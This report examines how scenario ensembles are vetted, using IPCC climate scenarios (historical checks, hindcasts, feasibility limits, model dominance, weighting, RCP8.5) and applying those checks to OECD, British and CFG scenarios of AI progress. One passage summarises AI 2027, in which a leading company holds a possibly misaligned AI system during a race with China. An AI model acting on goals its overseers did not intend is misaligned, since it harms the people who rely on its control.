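The IPCC's writing team set these ranges by expert judgement, and some are generous. A scenario with 5 EJ of solar and wind electricity in 2020 passed, though that is under 60% of the real amount. Solar and wind still caused the most failures, probably because both were growing so fast that a model using data a few years old started far too low. AI scenarios have the same problem with data that is only months old.

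The vetting also had a technical purpose. Before calculating warming, the IPCC adjusted each scenario's emissions to match the historical data and filled in emissions of any gases the modellers had not reported. If a scenario's initial emissions were very far from the historical data, the adjustment could distort the rest of the scenario.

In *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, Nappo calls this vetting minimal. It covers only the recent past. A scenario could begin with the right emissions, include a thousand new nuclear reactors in the next five years and still meet all eight ranges.

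The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), an association of modelling teams, has since set up the Scenario Compass Initiative, an open database available for the IPCC's next assessment. The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* requires each scenario to come from a formal quantitative model and run to at least 2040. The historical criteria in the IAMC's *Thresholds* are mostly stricter than those of AR6. Global CO2 from energy and industry, primary energy from coal, gas, oil and nuclear power, and the energy that reaches consumers must each lie within 20% of the record in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. Most figures for farming and forests may differ from the record by up to 20%, or 30% for 2025. Solar capacity in 2025 must lie between 1,867 and 3,272 gigawatts (GW), and wind capacity between 1,066 and 1,550 GW.

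To allow for the pandemic, the evaluators compare the scenario's 2020 values for fossil fuels and emissions with both the actual figures and the averages for 2018 to 2022, and use whichever is more favourable to the scenario.

In *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, Riahi, Clarke and colleagues applied an earlier version of the criteria, mostly with a 25% tolerance, to 1,595 scenarios. Only one scenario was out of range for coal in 2020, where they allowed 40%. For coal in 2025, 966 of the 1,538 scenarios with a figure were out of range. Modellers wrote many of these scenarios before 2025, for older projects, so the "historical" check tested a short forecast. A scenario that cut coal immediately to meet a climate target would now have a 2025 coal figure that is too low.

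Whether a scenario passes also depends on the tolerance the evaluators choose. Riahi and colleagues extrapolated the 2025 reference value for coal, 200.43 EJ, from the latest statistics. A scenario that held coal at its 2020 level of 160 EJ would be 20.2% below that value, so it would pass with a tolerance of 25% and fail with one of 20%.

### Hindcasting

In a hindcast, a modeller starts a model at a past date, gives it only what people knew then and compares its results with what happened next. This tests the model's rules for how things change over time, which checking its starting values can't do. Nappo lists hindcasting, along with observed trends and expert judgement, among the ways to support the assumptions in integrated assessment models.

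A good hindcast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers usually knew the past when they built the model and may have tuned it to fit. Nappo adds that many of the quantities involved lack long records, and that models treating social and technical change as gradual represent tipping points and political upheavals poorly.

A bad hindcast needs interpretation too. Nappo gives the example of a pre-2020 scenario in which European Union emissions grow. The scenario may have captured the underlying tendencies well even though a pandemic then cut emissions. Anyone who excuses a miss this way should be able to name the shock and show that it was large enough to explain the difference.

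### A worked case: the time horizon

The OECD scenarios of Hobbs and colleagues, with evidence up to October 2025, start the software time horizon at 137 minutes. This matches METR's August 2025 figure for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes. The OECD annex lists 217 minutes for GPT-5, which appears to be a misreading of 2:17. However, percentage tolerances are poorly suited to a quantity that doubles every few months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a starting value 40% too low, a gap that AR6 allowed for total CO2, equals a delay of 7 × log2(1/0.6), or about five months.

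The growth rate matters much more. The Government Office for Science puts the horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2024. A hindcast from there with a seven-month doubling time gives 4 × 2^(17/7), or about 22 minutes, for August 2025. METR measured 137 minutes, about six times as long. Getting from 4 to 137 minutes in 17 months takes 5.1 doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

Two measurements are weak evidence for a growth rate, and these two may come from different versions of METR's tasks. But even if the true value in March 2024 was 8 minutes instead of 4, the doubling time would still be only 4.1 months.

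The seven-month rule fit the record since 2019, so a tester could not have called Progress Continues implausible. Progress Accelerates is harder to defend. Its first doubling takes seven months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling time therefore falls to 3.3 months only with the eighth doubling, which begins in late 2028. For about three years, the horizon in the ensemble's fastest scenario would grow more slowly than it had in the 17 months before the scenario was written. A tester in October 2025 could have asked for the scenario to start at the recent pace, or for an explanation of why progress would slow down before speeding up.

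The British scenarios of June 2026 have a different problem. The one in which progress slows passes or fails depending on a success rate that the office did not state. The office gives a horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, at a 50% success rate, and in this scenario AI systems complete tasks of "days" by 2030. If "days" means three working days, or 24 hours, at the same 50% rate, the horizon doubles once in almost five years, which is closer to a standstill than a slowdown. If the office meant an 80% success rate for 2030, the starting value must be lowered to match. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50% and roughly 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of about five and a half. If that factor still holds, the starting value is 2.2 hours, and reaching 24 hours takes about three and a half doublings, one every 17 months, which is a believable slowdown.

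### Internal consistency

Scenario writers often use morphological analysis to find outcomes that could occur together. They list the main uncertainties and a few outcomes for each, compare the outcomes in pairs, and discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, whose scenarios were drawn up in 2023, is a clear example. The office grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, such as lower and higher capability, which made 2^5 = 32 combinations. Outcomes of different uncertainties form 40 pairs to compare, and each rejected pair rules out eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can each go either way. This process left 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five that became scenarios.

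Only the cut from 32 combinations to 13 was based on plausibility. The experts then voted for a diverse and interesting set, so the vote doesn't show that the eight losing combinations were less plausible than the winners. The office also left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios that would strain policies. A reader therefore can't conclude from a future's absence that the experts thought it impossible.

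CFG used the same method with nine yes-or-no questions, which make 512 combinations. It published some of its reasons for discarding pairs and triplets of answers, so outsiders can check them. For example, it dropped futures with powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) but no large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers. It said that such futures were not unlikely.

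Another CFG rule excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is a treaty. CFG defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its list of definitions, but as at least a year in its explanation of the rule. Under the first definition, the rule works for an American front-runner, but it also excludes scenarios with a Chinese front-runner, which the definition arguably allows.

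Experts can also dismiss as incoherent a future that later happens. The Government Office for Science reported that its experts thought higher capability fitted best with controlled access, because large firms would drive progress and control the models. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of the cost of its Western competitors, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models. The experts were partly right, since a few large companies still dominate the frontier. But a rule based on their judgement would have excluded scenarios that combine rapid progress with strong open models.

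Cross-impact balance analysis replaces these yes-or-no verdicts with scores. Experts rate how much each outcome of one factor supports or hinders each outcome of another, from −3 to +3. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give the formula for the total score of an outcome l of factor j:

θ_j(l) = Σ C_ij(z_i, l), summed over all factors i other than j

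Here z_i is the scenario's outcome for factor i, and C_ij is the score that this outcome gives to l. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, its outcome scores at least as high as the alternatives.

The example below uses capability, access and relations between countries, with two outcomes each. The scores are invented, but the signs in the first row follow the British experts, who thought that higher capability would favour controlled access and could set off an arms race. For each column, the opposite outcome gets the same score with the sign reversed.

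| Effect of | on higher capability | on controlled access | on rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capability | | +2 | +2 |
| Lower capability | | −2 | −1 |
| Controlled access | +1 | | 0 |
| Open access | −1 | | 0 |
| Rivalry | +2 | +1 | |
| Cooperation | −1 | −1 | |

In a future with higher capability, open access and rivalry, controlled access scores 2 + 1 = 3, so open access scores −3 and the future is inconsistent. Only two of the eight combinations pass: higher capability with controlled access and rivalry, and lower capability with open access and cooperation.

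Suppose a panelist argues that a country that is behind will release its models openly to undercut the leader. The panel agrees and changes one of the twelve scores, the effect of rivalry on controlled access, from +1 to −3. Controlled access now scores 2 − 3 = −1. This reverses both verdicts, so the open future passes and the one with controlled access and rivalry fails.

Larger studies make such errors harder to spot. Ross and Ross used 15 factors with three outcomes each, which makes more than 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. They had a language model simulate a panel of five experts to supply the scores. They then varied the scores at random and measured how often a scenario stayed consistent. This test exposes verdicts that depend on small differences in the scores, but not mistakes that the whole panel shares, and five experts simulated by one model are likely to share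 many. Human panels have weaknesses too, according to Ross and Ross, because they are small, dominant members can sway them, and they rarely record dissent. Ross and Ross also warn that a consistent set of scores does not guarantee a coherent story.

### Feasibility

A feasibility check compares the speed of change in a scenario with the speed that people have achieved before or could achieve with projects under way. According to the IAMC's *Descriptions*, the fastest deforestation on record was 16 million hectares a year, in the 1990s, and the fastest forest expansion was 10 million hectares a year, between 2000 and 2010. If forests in a scenario expand by 15 million hectares a year in 2030, which is one and a half times the record, the evaluators mark it as a medium concern. This mark is a warning and, unlike a failure on the historical criteria, does not mean that the scenario has failed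 vetting.

For energy technologies the IAMC has two sets of limits for 2030:

| World total in 2030 | Medium concern outside | High concern outside |
|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity | 4,435–7,844 GW | 2,941–10,272 GW |
| Wind capacity | 1,776–2,736 GW | 1,351–3,407 GW |
| Nuclear capacity | 273–474 GW | 0–507 GW |
| Hydropower capacity | 1,266–1,728 GW | 1,051–2,279 GW |
| CO2 captured and stored per year | 51–190 Mt | 0–458 Mt |

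Riahi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the earlier version of these limits. Nuclear plants take at least five years to plan and build, so a plant that nobody had announced by 2025 will not be running in 2030. Solar farms are much faster to build, so the evaluators used a market outlook to set their limits. The highest solar limit was existing capacity plus 10%, plus twice the additions that analysts expected. Actual capacity will exceed that limit if additions are well over double what analysts expected.

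The limits change as data and methods do. The medium limit for onshore wind in 2030 was 2,853 GW in the earlier version and is now 2,402 GW, so a scenario with 2,600 GW that previously raised no concern now gets a medium flag. Some flags have also been caused by bad reporting. The solar capacities reported for several models were far too low for the electricity generated, and the evaluators made an exception for them.

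The same approach works for physical limits, such as those on training compute. CFG assumes that the largest training run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and that this figure initially grows 3.5-fold a year in its Take-off scenario. If each later growth factor is 0.9 times the one before, the largest run in 2030 uses about 1.7 × 10^29 operations. This exceeds the upper bound CFG cites, which is Epoch AI's estimate that 10^29 operations will be feasible by then. The excess doesn't rule the scenario out, since CFG allows for exceptional joint projects and Epoch's limit covers only models trained from scratch, but the authors would have to say which applies.

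Precedent is a much worse guide to what AI systems will be able to do. Suppose a tester in March 2024 had capped the growth of the time horizon at one doubling every seven months, the average that Kwa and colleagues later found for the years since 2019. The cap for February 2026 would have been 39 minutes, but the actual time horizon was 12 hours. Construction times limit how quickly power plants and chip factories can be added, but no comparable limit applies to finding a better training method. A feasibility flag therefore deserves more weight when a scenario depends on construction than when it depends on better training methods.

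### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses scenario writing to test policies. A policy's advocate has to write a plausible scenario in which somebody adopts it and the world is better as a result. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a country in the scenario could gain by breaking an agreement, the writer has to explain why it doesn't.

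The group found a flaw in its own plans this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI system that programs better than any human. While writing, it realised that such an agreement would be hard to sustain without technology for verifying compliance, much of which did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its policy priorities.

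Another of its examples is legal liability for AI companies. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has a powerful system that may be misaligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Liability law changes little at that point because the company fears losing the race more than a lawsuit. The group accepts that liability could help in a different scenario, in which criminals misuse AI and courts still have time to act. People who disagree about the policy can then debate which scenario is more plausible, which is easier to argue about.

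British officials could test a proposed policy this way by writing it into their government's scenarios. A policy that passes may still be a bad one. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm, which exposes unrealistic bids but doesn't show that the firm deserves the contract. A failure isn't conclusive either, since another writer might find a way to make the policy work.

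The group worries most that writers will become attached to their own scenario. Psychologists have found that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and someone who has spent months on the details of one future can imagine it very easily. The group therefore advises choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

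## Checking the set as a whole: the criticisms of climate ensembles

A set of scenarios can be misleading even if each one passes every check on its own, because the scenarios may be near-copies of each other or whole groups of futures may be missing. Researchers have criticized the IPCC's collection on both grounds, and many of their criticisms go back to a decision about who should produce the scenarios.

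### From commissioning to collecting

The 40 scenarios that the IPCC commissioned for its 2000 report were a structured ensemble, meaning that somebody decided in advance what the set should cover. They were meant to cover a wide variety of emission paths that fitted existing knowledge of nature, economies and technology. Four of the scenarios became baselines for other research. A baseline describes a world without new climate policy, and modellers add policies to it to see what those policies achieve and cost.

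Nappo traces how this arrangement ended. As the models gained influence, critics looked at their assumptions more closely. Results depended on the limits modellers set for renewable energy and carbon removal. The models also calculated the cheapest way to meet a target without accounting for who had caused the emissions, which critics saw as a bias towards technological solutions. At an IPCC workshop in 2005, participants raised "a potential conflict of interest", because the IPCC was both creating scenarios and assessing them. Many modellers also belonged to the working group that assessed the scenarios.

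The IPCC then gradually gave up control of the scenarios. For its Fourth Assessment Report, in 2007, it invited researchers to submit scenarios but kept control of the baselines. From the Fifth, in 2014, it left the baselines to researchers too. In the Sixth (AR6), it declared itself neutral about the assumptions behind the scenarios.

The IPCC's physical climate scientists still design their set of simulations. Their Coupled Model Intercomparison Project endorses research questions in advance and takes a fixed type of simulation from each model, so that no model dominates. The group that assesses emission scenarios sets no limit on how many scenarios a model may contribute. Both groups are instructed to be relevant to policy but neutral about it, which the climate scientists try to achieve by balancing their set and the scenario group by not choosing what goes into its own.

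### Related models and prolific teams

Open collection produces an ensemble of opportunity, whose members are less independent than their number suggests. The 1,202 AR6 scenarios that passed vetting and received a warming estimate come from only 13 model families (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025, *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*). These families also share some ancestry, and hardly anyone has studied how closely they are related. Nappo replies that physical climate models have common origins too, so going back to a designed set would not solve this problem.

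Some model families also account for far more scenarios than others. Four supplied two thirds of the 1,202 scenarios, and one study supplied almost half. Of the 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot (a temporary rise above the limit), 41 come from one family, REMIND.

Sognnaes and Peters removed each model and each study in turn and recalculated 27 medians from the IPCC's summary for policymakers. Without the REMIND model, the median cut in greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2030 rises from 43% to 50%. Governments wrote the 43% figure into the Sharm el-Sheikh Implementation Plan of 2022, and they might have agreed on a different number if REMIND's team had submitted no scenarios. Removing REMIND also lowers the median cut in coal by 2050 from 95% to 83%, and the cut in gas from 43% to 29%. REMIND's scenarios reduce emissions more slowly at first than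 most others, and they use less coal and more oil.

Other results hardly change. The median year in which CO2 emissions reach net zero, when removals balance remaining emissions, shifts by about a year at most. This is partly because the two largest families happen to lie close to the median. Several smaller families give very different years but have too few scenarios to affect the median.

Comparisons between targets can also mislead. The REMIND model family most often dominates the medians for scenarios with little or no overshoot, while the MESSAGE family most often dominates the medians for scenarios with high overshoot. An apparent effect of overshooting may therefore be partly a difference between the two model families.

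### Why the median carries no probability

Suppose three model families estimate the same quantity. Family A submits 90 runs that all give 20, family B submits five that give 40, and family C submits five that give 60. The median, the middle value of the 100 runs in order, is 20. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the runs, is 20 to 20, so the estimate looks certain. If each family gets a third of the weight instead, the same runs give a median of 40 and an interquartile range of 20 to 60.

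Weighting families equally is not obviously right either. If B and C turned out to be two versions of one family, A would get half the weight, and any value from 20 to 40 could serve as the median.

Pollsters can correct an uneven sample because they know the population. If a third of voters are over 60, they should get a third of the weight. Sognnaes and Peters ask what the corresponding population of scenarios would be. It could be every published scenario, or every plausible one, including those that nobody has modelled. Modellers also build scenarios to answer different questions. One study estimates the cost of avoiding overshoot, and another examines what happens if renewable energy keeps getting cheaper. The spread of results therefore partly reflects differences between the questions rather than uncertainty about a single answer.

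Nappo concludes that the average scenario and the interquartile range of the AR6 collection have no probabilistic meaning. They describe what modellers submitted. If half of the scenarios reach net zero between two dates, it doesn't follow that the world has a 50% chance of doing so.

This argument does not rule out statistics for every ensemble. The philosopher Corey Dethier defends them for some sets of physical climate models in *When is an ensemble like a sample?* (2022). He argues that these calculations, like any other statistical inference, require good reason to think that their assumptions correctly describe how the data relate to what is being estimated. Physical modellers are better placed to give such reasons because they run many models on the same experiment and can compare the results with observations. Nappo considers his conclusion compatible with Dethier's because he regards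 the IPCC's unstructured collection of emission scenarios as a special case.

### What the collection leaves out

About 90% of the AR6 scenarios use one "middle-of-the-road" baseline, SSP2. Their population figures, for example, cluster around SSP2's projection of just over 9 billion people in 2100, while the United Nations' median projection in 2019 was nearly 11 billion.

The concentration on SSP2 was unplanned. Nappo thinks modellers probably considered SSP2 the most plausible baseline. Ambitious targets are also more likely to be achievable in a model that assumes SSP2 than in one that assumes regional rivalry (SSP3) or rapid growth on fossil fuels (SSP5), so more low-warming SSP2 scenarios reach the database.

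Nappo still defends the IPCC's main conclusions. Without climate policy, SSP2 leads to between 2.1 and 3.9 °C of warming, so scenarios that start from SSP2 can still show what it takes to stay below 2 °C. They are less useful for judging whether a strategy would work in a harsher world. For example, a country that invests heavily in nuclear power on the assumption of international cooperation may be stuck with a poor choice if cooperation collapses. At an IPCC workshop in 2023, modellers discussed using the complete set of SSPs, or an extended one, to broaden the range of scenarios.

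Ensembles also leave out failed runs, because a team whose model finds no way to meet a target has no scenario to submit. Massimo Tavoni and Richard Tol drew attention to this in *Counting only the hits?* (2010). Suppose five models estimate the cost of a loose target at 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 4% and 5% of income, an average of 2.4%. For a strict target, the first three give 1%, 2% and 3%, and the other two have no solution. The average reported cost falls to 2%, so the strict target looks cheaper even though it costs more in every model that meets both targets.

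The IPCC partly corrects for this by scoring how unprecedented the changes in each scenario are. This exposes optimistic assumptions, but the failed runs are still missing from the ensemble. Listing them would help more, because readers could then see that two of the five models found no solution.

Post-growth economists, who reject continued economic growth as the premise of climate policy, also object that the models share the assumptions of mainstream growth economics. Nappo accepts that this matters but does not blame open collection, which the IPCC intended to admit many kinds of model. Before anyone can submit scenarios based on a different theory, somebody has to develop the theory, fund a model and train people to run it. However, open collection is not fully open, because teams with other kinds of model have to work hard to supply all the detail the database requires.

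The modellers are also a narrow group. Most of the models come from European institutions, followed by American ones, according to CICERO's *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*. In *Past peak prominence*, Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) found that a small number of men in Western Europe and the United States dominate this research, though its influence on the IPCC declined in AR6.

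Local knowledge can change the results. Nappo describes a study of biofuels in Brazil, where sugar cane, mills and distilleries support many jobs. In global models, the recommended energy mix for Brazil was much the same as for other regions, while models built for the region left out savings that depend on what the rest of the world does. Planners needed both kinds of model, but an open call does not ensure that anyone will combine them.

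### What agreement can still show

Agreement between models can support a conditional claim even when the median has no probabilistic meaning. In every AR6 scenario that meets the 1.5 °C target, greenhouse gas emissions peak by 2025. Nappo regards this as evidence about what the target requires, because different teams had explored a wide range of realistic routes, including some with delayed action. If routes with a later peak were easy to find, at least one team should have found one. The finding does not predict when emissions will peak.

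The strength of this argument depends on how independent the models are. Suppose that a workable late route exists and that each of 13 model families has a 50% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 13 miss it is 1 in 8,192. But if there is also a 10% chance that a shared assumption makes them all miss it, the overall chance that all 13 miss it rises to slightly above 10%. Adding more models with the same assumption cannot bring it below 10%.

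Agreement among scenarios is also worthless as evidence if the modellers built it in. In many scenarios from the ENGAGE study, greenhouse gas emissions do not reach net zero before 2100 because the study's design did not require it. Counting these scenarios as evidence that net zero has to come late would be circular.

Disagreement among scenarios can also be informative. *Seeing the forest for the scenarios*, a paper on summarising large sets, examines 56 ENGAGE scenarios, produced by six models, in which warming returns to 1.5 °C in 2100 after a high overshoot. Renewable energy supplies between 532 and 1,131 EJ a year in 2100, and fossil fuels between 11 and 420 EJ, so in these models, at least, governments have a wide choice of energy sources for meeting the target. Sognnaes and Peters suggest, as a general test, that a finding is robust if it varies more between climate targets than between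 models and studies.

### Giving similar scenarios less weight

One remedy for near-copies is to count them less. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, published in *Nature Climate Change* in February, give scenario i the weight

w_i = R_i × Q_i / D_i

R_i is the scenario's relevance to the question and Q_i its quality, for example how closely it matches historical data. Both lie between 0 and 1. D_i is at least 1 and grows with the number of similar scenarios:

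D_i = 1 + Σ_n b_n Σ_j exp(−S_ijn² / σ_n²), with j running over all other scenarios

S_ijn is the distance between scenarios i and j on variable n, b_n is the importance of that variable, and σ_n is the radius within which two scenarios count as similar. If two scenarios are identical and no others are nearby, D = 2 and each gets half the normal weight. If the two are instead one radius apart on every variable, each keeps 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, of the normal weight. At two radii, each keeps 98%.

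Beath and colleagues first divided importance equally among four groups of variables. Several variables rise and fall together, so for their main results they kept eight and weighted them equally:

| Group | All 15 variables | Eight variables, used for the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | CO2 1/8; methane, nitrous oxide and sulphur 1/24 each | CO2 and nitrous oxide 1/8 each |
| Economy | Consumption and GDP 1/8 each | Consumption and GDP 1/8 each |
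| Mitigation | Carbon capture and storage, carbon price 1/8 each | Carbon capture and storage, carbon price 1/8 each |
| Energy | Energy delivered to users 1/8; oil, gas, coal, nuclear, biomass and other renewables 1/48 each | Nuclear and other renewables 1/8 each |

The change multiplies the importance of nuclear power by six and removes coal, which the remaining CO2 variable largely tracks.

When Beath and colleagues weighted the 97 scenarios for diversity alone, the median amount of carbon capture and storage in 2070 rose by 13%. The median year of net zero for CO2 barely changed, but the year for all greenhouse gases came a decade earlier. Other reasonable rules give different years for the same scenarios:

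| Rule for counting the scenarios | Median year of net-zero greenhouse gases |
|---|---|
| Each scenario equally | 2098 |
| By diversity (Beath and colleagues) | 2088 |
| Each study equally (Sognnaes and Peters) | 2085 |
| Each model equally (Sognnaes and Peters) | After 2100 |
| Leave out ENGAGE (Sognnaes and Peters) | 2084 |
| Leave out REMIND (Sognnaes and Peters) | After 2100 |

The median jumps like this because few scenarios reach net zero close to 2098, so a small shift in weight moves it a long way. In the supplement to the weighting paper, the median stays earlier under every set of importance weights and radii that the researchers tried. But all of those tests use the same formula, and giving each model equal weight makes the median later.

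The radius can decide the result, as the three invented families show. With a radius of 10, A's 90 runs count almost as one, and the median is 40. With a radius of 20, B's runs also count as partly similar to A's and lose most of their weight. Family A then holds 58% of the total weight, and the median is back at 20.

Beath and colleagues rebalanced the AR6 scenarios only modestly. They measured concentration by squaring each contributor's share and adding the squares, which gives 0.815 for shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, and 0.333 for three equal shares. Among the 97 scenarios, their weights reduced this index by 8–9% for models and 11% for studies. In the supplement, almost every version of the weighting made the mix of policy categories less even.

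The weighting formula discounts similar scenarios equally whether they come from one model, and may be duplicates, or from independent models, and may corroborate each other. It also gives more weight to unusual scenarios, which could encourage modellers to submit extreme ones. Beath and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn that people could choose weights to suit a preferred story. Weighting also cannot add futures that are missing from the submitted scenarios.

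### Changing how scenarios are collected

To fill gaps in an ensemble, somebody has to ask for the missing scenarios. *AR6 scenarios database* (Peters, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a partial return to designed sets of scenarios. Groups of teams would run agreed experiments on policy-relevant questions, after peer review of the questions and methods. Nappo adds that an overarching body could require the experiments to cover a range of models, baselines and targets. One set of experiments could deal with fairness between regions.

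Some evidence suggests that designing an ensemble helps. *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled* (Dekker and colleagues, 2023) separated the effects of the model, the climate target and other assumptions on AR6 results. According to Nappo, the method was informative mainly about differences between targets, because the AR6 collection contains so few scenarios with other baselines. Al Khourdajie and colleagues later applied a similar analysis to a structured ensemble and separated the effects of the baseline much better.

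Designing the set raises the old conflict of interest, because whoever chooses the experiments decides which policies receive attention, and governments may suspect bias. Peters and colleagues would also keep accepting individual studies, so that the set still covers unexpected questions. The set would then mix designed experiments with individual studies, and its medians would still have no probabilistic meaning.

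Other former IPCC authors have proposed a living database, which researchers could see and help to vet while it grows. In AR6, the IPCC released the full database only after it had finished its assessment. With a living database, researchers could notice a missing baseline in time to address it, and machine-learning tools might help to find such gaps. But access alone gives nobody a reason to do the vetting. Nappo also points out that agreement between teams is stronger evidence when they can't see each other's submissions. In a living database, teams could adjust their scenarios to match the others or to shift a headline figure.

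### The same checks on the AI ensembles

The OECD, British and CFG sets resemble the IPCC's scenarios of 2000 more than its present collection. Each publisher designed its own set and also vouches for it, so the objection from 2005 applies to all three. None of them has an outside body to assess its scenarios.

Hobbs contributed to all three sets, so the presence of a runaway-progress scenario in each may reflect one group's view of what belongs in such a set. Counting scenarios would be misleading here too. Progress continues at its recent rate in one of the OECD's four scenarios and in two of the five British ones. The British experts needed two scenarios to show different social outcomes at that rate, so the higher count does not mean they thought the rate more likely.

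A tester can apply the removal test to these sets by taking out METR's time horizons. The OECD would lose its figures for software tasks but keep its nine indicators of ability. The British set would lose much of the basis for its task lengths. CFG would keep its figures for training compute, which come from other data. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, the OECD and British sets will err in the same direction, and comparing them will not reveal the error. The error could be large. Over the 56 months of the OECD's projection, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 256-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months, the pace the OECD uses for driving, grows about sevenfold.

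Selection affects the AI sets differently. Climate models drop out when they cannot meet a target, whereas AI scenario writers chose futures partly for their usefulness to policymakers. The British experts voted for variety and the office excluded benign futures, so the share of British scenarios that go badly is no evidence of how large the risk is. Likewise, powerful open-weight models always lead to large-scale misuse in CFG's scenarios because of CFG's selection rule, so the pattern is no evidence of what such models would do.

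To find missing mechanisms, a tester can list the main drivers and look for any that take the same value in every scenario. British government policy is one such driver in the British set, and the relative pace of different abilities is one in the OECD's main scenarios. Reading the sets together closes some gaps, such as the lack of a plateau in the British one. Regional gaps are harder to close this way, because the three sets came from a British government office, a European think tank and an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An official in a poorer country that imports its AI systems would need to know how each future affects local jobs and access to models, and has good reason to ask whether anyone from such a country helped write the scenarios.

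Not all the climate methods work for AI scenarios. The three AI sets have only 14 main scenarios between them, mostly in prose, and no common list of variables. Similarity weights would work for the OECD's scores, but someone would first have to turn the other scenarios into numbers. Medians are even less useful than in climate research. The median of the OECD's four time horizons for software lies between 2 and 24 days, and splitting the slow scenario into two would lower it to 2 days.

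One person can read all of a small set and question every choice in it. Small sets are also cheap to repeat. A publisher could ask a second team, from another region and with no access to the first team's drafts, to write its own scenarios from the same evidence. Futures that both teams described would have some independent support, and any that only one team described would show what the other had missed.

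## Deciding when events have ruled a scenario out: the case of RCP8.5

A scenario that passed every check at publication can become untenable later, and someone has to decide whether it has. The longest argument over such a decision concerns RCP8.5, the highest of the four RCPs of 2011, and its successor SSP5-8.5. In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the world's climate models dropped the emission levels of both scenarios as implausible. By then critics had attacked RCP8.5 for years, and defenders had published a test that it passed. Both sides could cite data because they were testing different claims.

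### What the pathway was for

Climate models need so much computing power that research groups can run only a few scenarios on them. The designers of the RCPs therefore wanted a handful of pathways that would lead to clearly different amounts of warming. They fixed four levels of heating for 2100 and then looked for emissions that would produce them. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that RCP8.5, the highest pathway, lay at about the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy, and that around 40 scenarios in the literature reached a similar level. RCP8.5 was meant to show what very high emissions would do. Strong heating also helps physicists distinguish the effect of greenhouse gases from natural variation.

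Most of the emissions in RCP8.5 come from coal. The scenario assumes that the population grows fast, technology improves slowly, and people burn about 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as in 2019 (five or eight times in other accounts). SSP5-8.5 assumes instead that the population peaks in 2050 and economies grow very quickly, but it requires a similar expansion of coal. Someone testing RCP8.5 in 2011 could have chosen coal use as the observable on which it most depended.

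A 6.5-fold rise in coal use over 80 years takes growth of 2.4% a year. That rate was not extreme, since coal use had just risen by nearly 50% in a decade, or about 4% a year. The scenario was demanding because growth had to continue for the rest of the century.

### How it became "business as usual"

The paper that introduced RCP8.5 described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Its lead author, Keywan Riahi, meant that it was at the upper end of the scenarios without climate policy, and he told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer. The other three RCPs all included climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare worlds with and without it had little to use besides RCP8.5. Hundreds of papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Some of the RCPs' developers had warned in 2010 that it could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three, because the pathways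 rested on different assumptions about society and technology.

Labelling RCP8.5 "business as usual" changed what would count as a failure. Low emissions do not refute the claim that very high emissions are possible, but "business as usual" is a claim about what will probably happen if governments do nothing more. That claim had little support even in 2011, when about nine in ten published no-policy scenarios had lower emissions than RCP8.5. The IPCC advised against the label in its 2022 report on cutting emissions, as quoted by a University of Hamburg climate blog.

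### Comparing the pathway with emissions

Global CO2 emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck* that emissions have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade. The early agreement was weak evidence for RCP8.5, because all the pathways start from the same base year. Glen Peters, a climate researcher at CICERO, told Hausfather that every scenario looks on track in its first years.

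The best-known defence of RCP8.5 is *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, by Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020). They found that the scenario's total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of actual emissions. They also judged RCP8.5 the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and called its emissions in 2100 "still highly plausible".

A wrong growth rate shows up slowly in a running total. If emissions grow by 1% a year and a pathway has them growing by 2%, then after 15 years the pathway's annual emissions are 16% too high, but its total is only 7% too high. After 95 years, its annual emissions are two and a half times the real ones.

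The close match also depended on two errors cancelling out, since RCP8.5 had too much CO2 from fossil fuels and too little from changes in land use. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy answered in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* that climate models respond to the total amount of CO2 in the atmosphere, whatever its source. That is a good defence of using RCP8.5 to study the climate of 2040, but a poor one of the pathway's second half, because the growth there comes from fossil fuels, the part that was already too high.

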